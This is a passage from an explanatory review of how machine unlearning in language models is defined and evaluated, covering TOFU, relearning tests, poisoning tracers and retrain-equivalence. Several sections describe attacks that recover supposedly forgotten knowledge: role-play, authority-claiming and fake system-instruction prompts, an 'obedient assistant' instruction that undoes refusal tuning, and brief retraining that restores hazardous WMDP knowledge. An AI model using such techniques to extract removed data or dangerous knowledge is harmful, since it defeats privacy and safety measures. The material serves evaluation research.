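| RWKU | Famous people | Blanks, questions, membership inference and adversarial prompts | No |
| WMDP | Hazardous biology, chemistry and cybersecurity | Accuracy on multiple-choice questions | No |

On measures that don't compare the unlearned model with a retrained one, a lower score counts as better forgetting. Yoon and colleagues object that a retrained model may still give a partly correct or sensible answer, which would share some words with the reference answer. A model that refuses every question shares none, so it gets a better score than the retrained model.

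TOFU comes closest to the original definition. It consists of 4,000 questions and answers about fictional authors, 20 for each author. A language model knows nothing about these authors until it is fine-tuned on TOFU, so researchers can easily produce the retrained model by fine-tuning the original model again without the authors to be forgotten. For each question about those authors, TOFU computes a "truth ratio", which compares the probabilities the model assigns to wrong answers with the probability it assigns to a reworded correct answer. TOFU's main score, forget quality, is the p-value of a statistical test for a difference between the truth ratios of the unlearned and retrained models.

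A forget quality of 0.9 therefore means that the test found no sign of a difference, not that the model has forgotten 90% of anything. With two forgotten authors there are only 40 questions, so the test can detect only a large difference (at the usual 5% level, a gap of about 0.3 between the two cumulative distributions, which run from 0 to 1). Yoon and colleagues add that several later papers use TOFU's questions but leave out the retrained model, and judge success by whether the unlearned model fails to reproduce the answers.

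### Strategic questioning

In *Can LLMs Truly Forget?*, Gupta, Surisetty and colleagues (August 2026) tested whether the answers could still be recovered from models with high forget quality. They fine-tuned the three-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 on all of TOFU's authors, then applied several unlearning methods. For the four methods that change the model's parameters, they tried to recover the facts about two forgotten authors.

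A second language model wrote the prompts and revised those that failed. Some prompts asked the tested model to play a role, claimed authority or imitated system instructions. Others presented the question as hypothetical or multiple choice, or began a text for the model to finish. A third model scored how much of the reference answer each response revealed, from 0 to 1, and any score above 0.2 counted as a recovery.

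| Method | Forget quality | Recovery rate |
|---|---|---|
| No unlearning | – | 87.5% |
| NPO | 0.919 | 72.8% |
| SimNPO (a simplified version) | 0.999 | 74.7% |
| AltPO (also rewards plausible other answers) | 0.919 | 75.3% |
| RMU (scrambles internal activations) | 0.765 | 84.3% |

The three methods with a forget quality above 0.91 thus lowered the recovery rate by at most 15 percentage points. Microsoft, where three of the researchers work, publicised the result in November under the title *Forgotten, or just hidden?* (2026).

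Some of the recovered answers are hard to explain except as memory. One unlearned model answered a question about awards by stating that an invented Kuwaiti author had won the Prix Goncourt, in the exact words of the reference answer. But the recovery rates are hard to interpret, because the paper gives no rate for a model that never trained on the two authors. Forget quality uses such a model, but only for the ordinary questions. A model that never trained on the authors could still guess some answers from their names. In the paper's showcase example, a prompt gets an unlearned model to answer that Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti was born in Kuwait City, and another question asks whether he is male.

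The judge's errors make the missing control more important. One of the researchers checked ten responses by hand and found that the judge was right about seven, missed one real leak, and counted two wrong answers as leaks. It gave a score of 0.739 to a response that said the author's parents were an architect and a journalist, when the reference answer was a florist and a game developer. A model that retained none of the information but made up fluent biographies might therefore have a recovery rate well above zero, particularly since failed prompts got further attempts. Ten examples are too few to estimate how often the judge made such errors.

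It is also unclear how much the prompting strategies contributed. Prompts that did little more than ask for the answer recovered 77.5% to 82.5%, while multiple choice, a more elaborate format, recovered 45% to 70%. Part of the gap between forget quality and recovery probably arises because forget quality compares probability ratios, and a model can have unremarkable ratios and still give the right answer.

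Gupta and colleagues also translated the questions into seven other languages and asked them plainly. Only 2.95% of the responses counted as leaks, but this test used a different measure, a ROUGE score above 0.3, and the researchers warn against comparing the figures directly. They report no leaks in Arabic, Hindi or Japanese, but don't say how well the model answered in those languages before unlearning. It may never have been able to answer the questions in them, or ROUGE, which measures text overlap, may not work well for those scripts.

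The experiment covered one small model, one benchmark and 40 questions, so the figures may not carry over to other models or to facts about real people. An earlier audit, *Does Machine Unlearning Truly Remove Model Knowledge?* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), got more mixed results. It measured how much of the reference answer a model's response contained, and tried several attacks to extract more of it. Unlearning ten TOFU authors with NPO lowered a Llama 2 model's score from 0.73 to 0.26, and the best of seven attacks raised it only to 0.30.

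Refusal was much easier to undo. On Llama 3, rejection tuning on 30 famous people had lowered the score from 0.79 to 0.46, and an instruction to play an obedient assistant brought it back to 0.81. Chen and colleagues tried the same kind of instruction on Eldan and Russinovich's Harry Potter model, and its score rose from 0.57 to 0.78, compared with 0.97 before unlearning. (They had chosen 35 questions that separated the original model from the unlearned one, which exaggerates the initial drop.)

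### Testing the weights with independent facts

As with membership inference, failing to get information out of a model by questioning it proves little, because a better prompt might have worked. Yoon and colleagues also cite studies in which supposedly forgotten content came back after a little further training, or after quantisation, which only rounds a model's parameters to save memory. Some researchers therefore test the parameters more directly.

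Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, start from a definition. Take a question that nobody can answer by guessing, such as whether the World Health Organization was founded in 1948 or 1949. Let $Y$ be the answer, $\theta$ the parameters after training and $U(\theta)$ the parameters after unlearning. The information is gone if

$$I(U(\theta);\,Y) = 0$$

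where $I$ is mutual information, a measure of how much one quantity reveals about another. If the organisation had been founded in 1949 instead of 1948, and the training documents had said so, the unlearned parameters should have come out the same apart from the usual randomness of training.

Nobody can calculate how much supposedly removed information remains in a language model, so Deeb and Roger approximate it with a relearning test. The test checks how quickly a model regains the information after a little further training, compared with a model that never had it. The simplest version trains the model on the forgotten facts again and counts the steps. But any model will learn facts it is trained on, so without a good baseline it is hard to tell what speed suggests the information was still there.

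Deeb and Roger avoid this by making the model unlearn a set of facts that can't be inferred from one another, retraining it on four fifths of them and testing it on the rest. Suppose a developer has removed the birthdays of a hundred chemists. If training the model on 80 of them makes it answer correctly about the other 20, the training must have undone whatever was stopping the model from giving those dates, since it can't have taught them. Birthplaces would be less suitable, because the model could too often guess them from surnames.

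They tested three methods on Llama 3: gradient ascent combined with ordinary training on retained data, RMU, and training on wrong answers. Three of their four datasets covered things the model had learned in its original training, namely the years of twentieth-century events, academic subjects, and hazardous knowledge from WMDP. Whenever a method left the model's other abilities largely intact, retraining brought accuracy on the held-out questions back to at least 88% of what the original model achieved after the same retraining. Even when RMU was made strong enough to reduce accuracy on the retained questions to 25%, retraining still recovered most of the years.

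The fourth collection consisted of random birthdays for random names, which the researchers had first taught the model by fine-tuning. RMU failed here as well. For the other two methods, the recovery rate was below 35%. That is close to the rate for a model that had never seen the birthdays, which reached at most 31.2% after the same retraining. Guessing would give 25%. Judging by this test, these two methods seem to have removed the birthdays.

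The birthdays are also the only one of the four collections that cleanly tests the original definition of unlearning. The researchers knew exactly which records contained them, and a model fine-tuned without those records couldn't know them. RMU's failure on the birthdays is therefore a failure of the method, since the definition specified the right goal. For the other three collections, the researchers had GPT-4o write new texts stating the facts, and applied the unlearning methods to those texts. The model had never trained on them, so the methods failed at concept removal.

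Deeb and Roger suspect that fine-tuning changes a model only superficially, which would make its effects easier to reverse. They had only one collection of facts added by fine-tuning and leave the question open. But TOFU also uses fine-tuning to teach the model its fictional author profiles, so a method that does well on TOFU may do much worse on facts from the original training.

To check that the test can detect well-hidden knowledge, they hid some deliberately. They taught a model random birthdays by changing only the first half of its layers, until it got 98% right. Then they trained it to withhold some of those birthdays by changing only the second half, so the information had to still be in the first half. Accuracy on the withheld birthdays fell to 35%, and retraining soon brought it back to 83%. The test could still miss information if a method hid each fact in a different way, because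 recovering one fact would not recover the others. A low recovery rate is evidence of removal but doesn't prove it.

### Poison as a tracer

Data poisoning creates another kind of target that a retrained model would clearly lack. In *Machine Unlearning Fails to Remove Data Poisoning Attacks*, which Yoon and colleagues cite for this point, Pawelczyk, Di and colleagues (2024) altered a small part of the training data, trained image classifiers and language models on it, and gave eight unlearning methods the complete list of altered records.

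Goel and colleagues used only partial lists of the poisoned data. With the complete list, retraining on the remaining data would have removed all of the poison's effects.

One conventional attack made a language model misjudge the sentiment of any text containing a trigger word, such as "Disney", and another lowered a classifier's overall accuracy. In the attack most useful for measurement, which was harmless, the researchers added faint random noise to some training images, kept a copy of the noise, and later looked for traces of it in the model.

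To do this, they take the original, clean version of an image and calculate its input gradient $g$, which describes how the model's loss would change if each pixel changed slightly. They then compare it with the noise $\xi$ they had added to that image:

$$I = \frac{\langle g, \xi \rangle}{\epsilon\,\lVert g \rVert}$$

The top line multiplies the two lists of numbers entry by entry and adds up the results. $\epsilon$ is the standard deviation of the noise. If the model has no trace of the noise, $I$ averages zero with a standard deviation of 1. Training on the noisy images raises the average above zero, and perfect unlearning would return it to zero.

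A single image gives little evidence, but averaging over many makes the test sensitive. With 400 poisoned images, chance alone moves the average by about $1/\sqrt{400} = 0.05$, so a remaining shift of 0.25, five times that, would be very hard to attribute to chance. The test needs one trained model, whereas a good membership inference attack may need hundreds. Since the noise was random, the model can't have learned it from the retain set.

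None of the eight methods removed the effects of all the attacks, even with a fairly large compute budget. Each method's performance depended on the type of poison and the task, so success against one attack did not reliably predict success against another. Pawelczyk and colleagues conclude that these methods currently offer little advantage over retraining.

### Why forgotten knowledge comes back so quickly

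*Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (Xiao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) offers an explanation for the results of relearning tests. The study examined the activations inside Llama 3.1, which are the long lists of numbers that its layers pass on as they process a text. It used principal component analysis, which splits the variation in these lists into separate directions, called components, and ranks them by how much of the variation each accounts for. A few components accounted for most of the variation in the forget set, and many smaller ones accounted for the rest.

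Gradient ascent mostly changed the dominant components. Retraining on part of the forget set then reversed these changes, often by more than 90%, while changes to minor components survived much better. Under simplifying assumptions, the share of a change that an attacker reverses in $T$ training steps is roughly

$$1 - e^{-c\,\sigma^2 T}$$

where $\sigma^2$ is the variance along the component and $c$ is a constant. Suppose $cT = 3$. The attacker then reverses 95% of a change along a component with a variance of 1, but only 3% of a change along one with a variance of 0.01. Dominant components are common to many texts, which is why training on some forgotten facts can restore others.

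Xiao and colleagues therefore designed a method that leaves the dominant components alone and concentrates the unlearning on the minor ones. They tested it with Deeb and Roger's procedure on WMDP's cybersecurity questions, of which the original model answered 57.6% correctly.

| Method | Accuracy after unlearning | Accuracy after retraining on other forgotten facts |
|---|---|---|
| RMU | 28.7% | 54.6% |
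| MLP Breaking | 27.3% | 55.8% |
| MLP Breaking with an earlier safeguard | 20.2% | 37.2% |
| The same, aimed at minor components | 25.9% | 31.6% |

MLP Breaking pushes the output of certain layers away from its original value, and the earlier safeguard removes the dominant components from each training step. RMU and the best new combination look almost equally successful right after unlearning. Retraining then reverses nearly all of RMU's unlearning, while the new combination stays within seven points of random guessing. With the new combination, the model's score on a broad test of general knowledge fell only from 65.1% to 64.7%.

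Much of the fragility therefore lies in the methods, and better methods can reduce it. But a model can also resist retraining for reasons other than missing information. By the formula above, a change to a minor component takes longer to reverse, so an attacker who trained the model for longer would recover more. (Xiao and colleagues argue separately that even unlimited training wouldn't reliably restore the component.) Deeb and Roger examined RepNoise, a method designed to make harmful fine-tuning difficult. By searching widely enough over learning rates and training lengths, they recovered as much accuracy as they got by fine-tuning the original model.

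## Is there a single retrained model to compare with?

Relearning tests and TOFU's forget quality both compare an unlearned model with one that never had the data. For a small classifier, that second model is fairly well defined. But developers train language models in stages, starting with pretraining on web text, followed by instruction tuning (training on example requests and responses), safety training, and often further training on mathematics or a company's own documents. The order of these stages affects the result, so a list of the data isn't enough to determine what retraining without some of it would produce.

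The order of training stages can change the final model, even when it has only one parameter, $w$. Suppose each stage pulls $w$ towards a target but penalises moving away from its previous value, so that $w$ ends up halfway between the two. Starting from 0, a stage with a target of 4 moves $w$ to 2, and a stage with a target of 8 then moves it to 5. In the opposite order, the first stage moves $w$ to 4 and the second leaves it there. Both models are trained on the same data, but they differ because the later stage has more influence.

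### A gap that grows at every step

Jiatong Yu and three colleagues at Princeton studied what this means for unlearning in *On the Impossibility of Retrain Equivalence in Machine Unlearning*. They call an unlearning method local if it needs gradients only from the forget set. Gradient ascent and NPO are local. Such methods are attractive because their running time depends on the size of the forget set, which may be a few pages, and not on trillions of tokens of retained data. But they have no information about the order in which the model learned things.

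The theoretical part of the paper uses linear regression in two stages, a larger version of the example above. One model trains on two datasets in one order and a second model trains on them in the other. Both then go through the same gradient ascent, in which each step changes the parameters $\theta$ to

$$\theta + \frac{2\eta}{k}\,X^{\top}(X\theta - y)$$

where $X$ holds the inputs of the $k$ records in the forget set, $y$ holds their labels and $\eta$ is the step size. Subtracting one model's step from the other's cancels $y$. The gap between their parameters, $\Delta$, therefore follows a simple rule:

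$$\Delta_t = (I + M)\,\Delta_{t-1}, \qquad M = \frac{2\eta}{k}\,X^{\top}X$$

Every step multiplies the gap by the same matrix. The gap grows in the directions that the forget set's inputs cover and stays the same in all others.

With one parameter, the matrix is a number. Gradient ascent moves $w$ away from the value that best fits the forget set, and the steps get larger as $w$ gets further away. Suppose the best fit is $w = 3$ and each step increases the distance from it by 10%. In one step, the two models at 4 and 5 move to 4.1 and 5.2, so the gap between them grows from 1 to 1.1. Even a gap of 0.01 grows to about 1.17 after 50 steps. Once the two models' predictions are far enough apart, they can't both be close to the same retrained model.

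But the same arithmetic applies to each model by itself. A model that starts at a distance of 1 from the fitting value is 117 away after 50 steps, and by then it probably resembles no retrained model. *Forgetting Has Neighbors* (2026) analyses linear regression with only one training history and finds that gradient ascent still departs from the retrained solution, mainly in its predictions for records similar to the deleted ones. So the theorem is partly about how unstable gradient ascent is. In practice developers stop after a few steps, and experiments are needed to show whether the order of training matters within them.

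### Four orders of the same four datasets

Yu and colleagues fine-tuned five Llama and Qwen models, with between one and 14 billion parameters, on four datasets: general instructions, TOFU's invented authors, school mathematics problems from GSM8K, and polite refusals of unsafe requests. They kept the first three in the same order and put the refusals first, second, third or last. They then made every model unlearn the refusals, using gradient ascent, NPO or SimNPO.

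Their forget score is the fall in the average log-probability of the unlearned refusal and twenty similar phrases. These are the scores for the smallest Llama model:

| When the model learned the refusals | Gradient ascent | NPO | SimNPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 7.89 | 1.93 | 1.05 |
| Second | 5.34 | 0.66 | 1.47 |
| Third | 6.35 | 1.22 | 1.47 |
| Last | 0.18 | 0.05 | 0.29 |

A score of 7.89 means that refusals became about 2,700 times less probable, while 0.18 means only 16% less probable. The material learned last was also the slowest to unlearn in 13 of the 15 combinations of model and method. On the largest Qwen model, gradient ascent made the refusals more probable when they had been learned last, possibly because it moved probability from the targeted wording to similar phrases.

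The side effects also depended on the order. For the two largest models, the change in accuracy on GSM8K differed by more than 20 percentage points between orders. With gradient ascent on the largest Qwen model, the change ranged from a gain of 6 points to a loss of 22.5 points.

Most of these figures come from single runs, because fine-tuning a 14-billion-parameter model through all four stages took about a day on four high-end GPUs. Yu and colleagues repeated the experiment with four random seeds on the smallest Qwen model, and the results agreed closely for the first few unlearning steps, then diverged. The differences between orders persisted at other learning rates, though the small Llama model was slow to forget recent material only at the higher rates.

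A smaller experiment tested whether the order also affects how far forgetting extends beyond the targeted wording. The researchers taught a model two differently worded compliant answers to each of 40 unsafe requests, as well as a refusal, in each of the six possible orders. They then used gradient ascent on one of the two wordings. In the two orders where the model had learned that wording first of the three, the other wording also became improbable. In the other four orders, only the targeted wording became improbable. So whether gradient ascent leaves a paraphrase of "Trieste" intact may depend on when the model learned each version.

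### Is matching a retrained model impossible?

The paper's title is broader than its result. Yu and colleagues exclude methods that use retained data, prepare for deletion during training, or provide certificates under stronger assumptions, so the result doesn't apply to SISA or noisy fine-tuning. They describe it as a triangle of desirable properties. When a model is trained in stages, an unlearning method can have at most two of the three: using only forget-set gradients, not needing to know the model's history, and matching a retrained model.

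On the project page for *On the Impossibility of Retrain Equivalence in Machine Unlearning*, the second condition is that "we don't know how these training stages are ordered". A developer usually knows the order for its own model, so the result is more of an obstacle for somebody who has downloaded an open model with no record of its training.

*Variance-Reduced (ε, δ)-Unlearning using Forget Set Gradients* (2026) presents a method that uses forget-set gradients in its updates and provably achieves $(\varepsilon, \delta)$-unlearning when the loss is strongly convex, so these gradients are not a problem in themselves. Such a loss has a single minimum, and every training run that reaches it produces the same model.

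A more basic objection is that the theorem's conclusion requires both models to have the same target, but under the original definition they don't. That definition treats the order of the stages as part of the training procedure. If one model learned mathematics before safety and the other learned them in the reverse order, each should match a model retrained in its own order. A difference between the two unlearned models therefore doesn't by itself show that either has failed.

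This objection weakens the theorem, but it doesn't account for the results of the main experiment. There, the other three stages always came in the same order, so leaving out the refusals gives the same training sequence in all four cases, and all four models had the same retrained model as their target. Their forget scores don't prove that they missed it, because each score measures a fall from that model's own starting point. But Yu and colleagues also found pairs of Llama models whose predictions were nearly identical before unlearning and then diverged. They don't report how close any of the models came to a retrained one, so the experiment shows that the method is unreliable but not how far its results were from retraining.

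The result also holds in the smaller experiment. Removing the targeted wording from the six orders leaves only two different sequences, each shared by three models. In each group of three, one model lost both wordings and the other two lost only the targeted one, although all three should have matched the same retrained model.

The objection also doesn't undermine Radić and colleagues' argument that different datasets can produce the same model but need different results after the same deletion. They give every dataset its own retrained target from the start, and they don't rely on gradient ascent or on stages. Their proof covers worst cases, and a language model stores far more about its data than the simple models in the proof do. But the information missing from the model can be considerable. For a classifier that stores only a threshold between two classes, preparing for the deletion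 of up to $m$ records requires storing at least on the order of $m$ times as much information as the threshold alone.

Specifying the order of the training stages still doesn't determine a single set of parameters. *Unlearning at Scale* notes that a developer who deletes some records can leave their places in the training sequence blank, or close the gaps and regroup the remaining records into new batches. Both count as training without the deleted data, but in four tests on a small language model they produced different parameters. The original definition allows for this variation by comparing distributions of models, but someone must first specify the training procedure.

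### What developers compare with instead

No developer retrains a frontier model to check one deletion request, and Yoon and colleagues accept that retraining is usually infeasible. They suggest using the best available substitute for the retrained model and stating what it does and doesn't approximate.

If a model saw the forget set only in fine-tuning, the developer can produce a retrained model by repeating just that stage without the forget set, as researchers do with TOFU. The same procedure gives the wrong reference for a page in the pretraining data, because the model has already learned from that page before fine-tuning begins.

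Researchers can also run the whole experiment at a smaller scale. In *Hubble*, Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) trained pairs of language models from scratch, with one or eight billion parameters. One model in each pair trained on ordinary web text. The other trained on nearly the same sequence of text, with book passages, biographies and test questions added. The researchers randomly assigned how many times each one appeared, up to 256. The first model therefore closely approximates the second retrained without the additions, and this comparison covers pretraining, which TOFU can't.

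The largest of these models trained on 500 billion tokens, compared with 15 trillion for Llama 3, and this difference in scale can affect the answer. Wei and colleagues found that models memorised a text less well when it made up a smaller share of the training data. A page that appears once could therefore leave a clear trace in the small model and almost none in the large one. They also found that a model can forget text that appears only early in training, so a small-scale study that adds the page at a different point in training could exaggerate or understate its effect.

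The third stand-in is a checkpoint, a copy of the model that the developer saved before training reached the forget set. This copy hasn't learned from the deleted records, but it also lacks everything the model learned afterwards. If it can't give the chemist's birthplace, the reason may be that it hadn't yet been trained on the other 39 documents.

### Using an old checkpoint to unlearn

A checkpoint can also be part of the unlearning method, as it is in SISA. *Unlearning at Scale* applies the same idea to a whole language model, using a detailed log of the original run to repeat the training from the checkpoint onward. When a random 5% of the records were deleted, the replay of a 2.8-billion-parameter model produced exactly the same parameters as a separate run without those records.

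The saving depends on where the records are in the training sequence. If $k$ records are scattered through it at random, the first one appears on average after a fraction $1/(k+1)$ of the sequence. The chemist's page alone would appear halfway through on average, but the first of all forty documents would appear after 2.4%, so the developer would have to repeat nearly the whole run.

Rezaei, Saberi and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Past*, avoid the replay. They take a checkpoint with parameters $\theta_0$ that has not seen the forget set, train it briefly on that set to get $\theta_1$, and subtract the change from the finished model, $\theta_D$:

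$$\theta_{\text{new}} = \theta_D - \alpha\,(\theta_1 - \theta_0)$$

The constant $\alpha$ controls how much to subtract. Rezaei and colleagues can also add back a similar change from a sample of retained data. Their formula resembles the one Mozafari and colleagues use to subtract corruption, but Mozafari's method measures the change on the finished model. Rezaei and colleagues think this is less accurate when the model has already learned the data, because the effect of the forget set is then mixed with everything else the model has learned.

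They tested the method on the seven-billion-parameter OLMo 2, whose checkpoints are public. After fine-tuning it on TOFU, they tried to make it forget 20 of the dataset's 200 authors. They then used GPT-4o to judge whether each answer was closest to the true answer, the retrained model's answer, or one of several other wrong answers.

| Method | Answers not closest to the truth | Answers closest to the retrained model's |
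|---|---|---|
| No unlearning | 19% | 14% |
| Subtraction on the finished model | 53% | 26% |
| NPO | 71% | 30% |
| RMU | 92% | 8% |
| Checkpoint from just before fine-tuning | 84% | 42% |

RMU looks best if the aim is only to stop the true answers. But it often refuses to answer, which a retrained model wouldn't do, so it comes last in the other column. The checkpoint method does better there, although 42% still seems low. Part of the shortfall may come from using one retrained model as the reference. A retrained model has to guess facts about authors missing from its training data, and a second one with a different random seed might guess differently. Rezaei and colleagues don't report how often the answers of two retrained models would match.

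Another of their tests is harder to pass by suppressing answers. They fine-tuned Llama 3.1 on false statements about well-known subjects, which lowered its accuracy on questions about those subjects from 64.8% to 44.3%. The aim of unlearning was to restore what the model had known before. NPO raised accuracy only to 48.5%, while the checkpoint method reached 64.0%.

The method also works despite some differences in training history. In one experiment, the model was trained on TOFU and then on about 20 million tokens of ordinary web text, and the reference model was trained in the same two stages without the forgotten authors. When the method used a checkpoint from before TOFU, forget quality was 0.70. With one from after TOFU, it was about a billionth, so the test could easily distinguish the unlearned model from the reference. It was therefore essential to know when the model was first trained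 on the data, which is information that isn't available to Yu's local methods.

The checkpoint can be fairly old, within limits. OLMo 2 had trained on about four trillion tokens before TOFU, and a checkpoint from 3.7 trillion worked about as well as the last one. With a checkpoint from 500 billion tokens, the share of acceptable answers about the authors to be remembered fell from 82% to 64%. If the chemist's forty documents were scattered through four trillion tokens, the first would appear on average after about 100 billion, earlier than any checkpoint in the test. The experiments also removed only data that the model had seen after pretraining, so they don't show how well the method would work on a page seen midway through pretraining.

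### How much do retrained models differ from each other?

If there are many possible retrained models, a developer can train a few and use the differences between them as a yardstick. Cho, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *Reference-Specific Unlearning Metrics Can Hide the Truth*, did this with three models retrained from different random seeds. They sampled 100 answers per question from each model under comparison and calculated how probable each model found the other's answers. Their score, FADE, is

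$$\mathbb{E}_{x \sim p_r}\left[\log\frac{p_r(x)}{p_u(x)}\right] + \mathbb{E}_{x \sim p_u}\left[\log\frac{p_u(x)}{p_r(x)}\right]$$

where $p_r$ and $p_u$ are the probabilities that the retrained and unlearned models give to an answer $x$. It is zero if the two models behave identically. Suppose a retrained model gives two possible answers a probability of 50% each. An unlearned model that splits them 90% to 10% scores 0.88. If it gives the second answer only a one-in-a-million chance, it scores 6.9. The score is therefore especially high when one model almost rules out something the other often says.

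FADE also avoids a weakness of TOFU's forget quality score, which is that the score depends on how the reference answers are worded. Cho and colleagues used gradient ascent to remove two authors from a version of Llama 3.1. On a logarithmic scale where zero is perfect, forget quality improved from −20.7 to −5.0, although the model still reproduced some of the original answers word for word. When they replaced TOFU's paraphrased answers with the originals, the score fell to −31.

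The retrained models differed from one another, but less than they differed from the unlearned models. When asked what an invented author's father did for a living, the retrained models gave the answer "a respected dermatologist in Taipei" probabilities of about 15%, 41% and 18%. Five other models had unlearned the author, each by a different method, and the closest of them gave that answer a probability of about one in a billion. None of the five methods reduced FADE to the level found between retrained models, and gradient ascent moved the model further from the retrained models the longer it ran.

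Image generators showed a similar pattern. Three models retrained without pictures labelled as Van Gogh's style responded to a request for one in much the same way, with browns, blues and wavy backgrounds. The FADE score between two retrained models was 1.9, compared with 108 between the original model and a retrained one. Two popular unlearning methods stopped a classifier from recognising the style in at least 98% of pictures, but their scores were 209 and 328, so they had moved the generator further from a retrained one. Their pictures had no particular style, which is another case of the Streisand effect.

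The lack of a single reference is unlikely to explain the methods' failure here, since they missed the whole range of retrained models by a wide margin. But that range is probably too narrow. Cho's retrained language models all started from the same pretrained Llama and differed only in fine-tuning. Models pretrained separately from scratch would presumably differ more, and they are the right comparison when the page to be unlearned was in the pretraining data.

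## What definitions have been proposed instead, and what is each good for?

The range of models that retraining could produce is the right target only if the requester wants a retrained model. The chemist who wants the birthplace forgotten doesn't want one, because a retrained model may still be able to state it. Some researchers have defended the old definition and narrowed the word "unlearning", while others have written new definitions for the new requests.

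### Keeping the definition and narrowing the word

In an ICML 2026 position paper, Yoon and colleagues argue that "machine unlearning" should mean only retraining equivalence for a precisely specified forget set. They call gradient ascent and NPO suppression, because both lower the probability of chosen outputs, and they call RMU obfuscation, because it scrambles a model's internal activations. They classify Eldan and Russinovich's Harry Potter method as knowledge editing, because it trains the model on replacement text. Training a model to say "I don't know" is refusal, and a filter around an unchanged model is an inference-time intervention.

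Triantafillou and colleagues would instead use "unlearning" for concept removal and "untraining" for the original task. "Unlearning" in a paper could therefore refer to either task, unless the paper names the model it compares its results with.

One of the five objections that Yoon and colleagues answer is that making a model lose a fact or refuse a dangerous question should be called unlearning, because it is useful and developers can often do it without the training data. They agree that it is useful, but reply that somebody has to choose what the model may produce. Even a method that works out which facts follow from a forbidden one depends on someone's decision about how far to follow the implications. Two papers can make different decisions and both report success, but their results can't be compared.

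Another objection is that many products only need to keep users from getting the content. Yoon and colleagues accept this when the only concern is that users might see the content, but not when the request is to remove the data's influence or when the content must stay hidden after further training. Others object that nobody can retrain a frontier model, and Yoon and colleagues reply that being hard to reach doesn't change the goal. A developer without a retrained model can name a substitute for it, or claim only that the model doesn't disclose the content.

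The most important objection here is that a retrained model may be the wrong target. It may answer from the remaining documents, or make something up because the evidence is gone. Yoon and colleagues regard both as correct behaviour for an unlearned model. By their standard, if models retrained without all forty documents confidently say that the chemist was born in Udine, the unlearned model should say so too. This is consistent, but it could give the chemist a new reason to complain. Cooper and colleagues point out that a false inference about someone's health can still violate that person's privacy.

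The last objection is a compromise that keeps "unlearning" as an umbrella term covering "data unlearning" and "behaviour unlearning". Yoon and colleagues would accept this if each label also specified what counts as evidence. This compromise seems the most likely outcome because "unlearning" is already widely used.

The proposal works well for record removal. For everything else, it provides terms but no tests, so a developer who agrees to call a method "suppression" still doesn't know how much suppression is enough.

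### Far from one distribution, close to another

Allouah, Guerraoui and Koyejo (2025), in *Distributional Machine Unlearning via Selective Data Removal*, offer a test for requests about a whole kind of data, such as toxic language. They treat each kind as a probability distribution, which gives the probability of every possible item. Let $p_1$ be the distribution of unwanted data, $p_2$ that of the data to keep, and $p$ that of the training data after editing. The edit succeeds if

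$$\mathrm{KL}(p_1 \,\|\, p) \ge \alpha \qquad \text{and} \qquad \mathrm{KL}(p_2 \,\|\, p) \le \varepsilon$$

$\mathrm{KL}(q \,\|\, p)$, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how badly $p$ predicts data that really come from $q$. It is zero if the two are identical. The first condition puts the edited data at least $\alpha$ away from the unwanted kind, and the second keeps them within $\varepsilon$ of the wanted kind. (This $\varepsilon$ is unrelated to the one in approximate unlearning.)

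Suppose a forum gives every comment a politeness score. Abusive comments average 0 and ordinary ones average 2. The scores in each group follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. The divergence between two such curves is half the squared distance between their averages, here $2^2/2 = 2$. Deleting every abusive comment leaves only ordinary ones, which gives $\alpha = 2$ and $\varepsilon = 0$.

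If the developer can tolerate an $\varepsilon$ of 0.1, the average may move by $\sqrt{0.2} \approx 0.45$. At an average of 2.45, the divergence from the abusive comments is $2.45^2/2 \approx 3$. Allouah and colleagues prove that the best possible trade-off for such curves is

$$\varepsilon = \left(\sqrt{\alpha} - \sqrt{\mathrm{KL}(p_1 \,\|\, p_2)}\right)^2, \qquad \alpha \ge \mathrm{KL}(p_1 \,\|\, p_2)$$

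So under this definition, a collection politer than the ordinary comments gets a higher removal score than the ordinary comments themselves. Under retraining equivalence, a model trained on the ordinary comments alone would be perfect, and making it any politer would be a mistake. To push the average past 2, the developer would have to delete some ordinary comments too or add unusually polite ones, because deleting abusive comments isn't enough.

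The practical advantage is that the developer may not have to delete everything. Allouah and colleagues rank the unwanted items by how far they lie from the average of the wanted data and delete the furthest first. In a simulation with two very similar groups, this method needed a fifth as many deletions as random choice to achieve half the effect of full removal. On CIFAR-10, deleting the top-ranked half of the cat photographs halved a classifier's accuracy on cats. Random deletion had to remove 1.6 times as many photographs for the same result.

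Real text was harder. A toxic-comment detector was trained on data in which 8.6% of comments contained common profanities. It still caught about 88% of such comments until most of them had been removed from the training data. Lowering that rate to around 70% required removing 95% of them when they were deleted at random, and about 80% when they were deleted in the order given by the best ranking. Because the detector was meant to catch toxic comments, "forgetting" them made it less useful.

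The divergence is also an average, so it can be high even when some of the unwanted data is untouched. Suppose abusive comments make up 10% of the data, half of them insults and half threats, and the divergence depends only on how common each kind of comment is. Deleting half of each raises the divergence from 2.3 to 2.9. Deleting about the same number of comments, all of them threats, so that one remaining comment in a million is a threat, raises it to 7.7. The second edit is far better by this measure, even though it leaves every insult in place.

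Allouah and colleagues also prove that a model $h$ trained on the edited data has a loss on the unwanted data that exceeds the best achievable loss by at least $\alpha - \delta_1$, where $\delta_1$ is the divergence between the two datasets' inputs, ignoring labels. If the datasets differ only in their inputs, $\delta_1$ can be as large as $\alpha$, in which case the bound guarantees nothing. In the chemist's case, this could happen if questions about the birthplace became rare in the training data but the few that remained were still answered with "Trieste".

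Pandey and Kulkarni (2026), in *Statistical Unlearning of Distributions*, replace the divergence with two guessing games. In the first, a player sees an item and guesses whether it came from the edited data or the unwanted data. This must be at least as easy as telling apart two bell curves chosen by the developer. In the second, the player guesses between the edited data and the wanted data, which must be at least as hard as telling apart a second pair of curves. If the first pair's averages are 2 apart and the second's are 0.2 apart, the best player is right at least 84% of the time in the first game and at most 54% in the second. These percentages are easier to explain to a regulator than nats, the unit of the divergence, and the new definition implies the old one. Pandey and Kulkarni also prove that the two deletion methods, random and ranked, achieve less than the theory allows.

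Both papers assume that a keyword filter, a classifier or a person has already picked out samples of the unwanted data, so they wouldn't help the developer in the chemist example find the 28 missed documents. The framework suits toxic language or spam, where there are thousands of examples and it makes sense to talk about reducing their overall influence, but it is a poor fit for a single birthplace mentioned in forty documents.

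### Is the target the model or its outputs?

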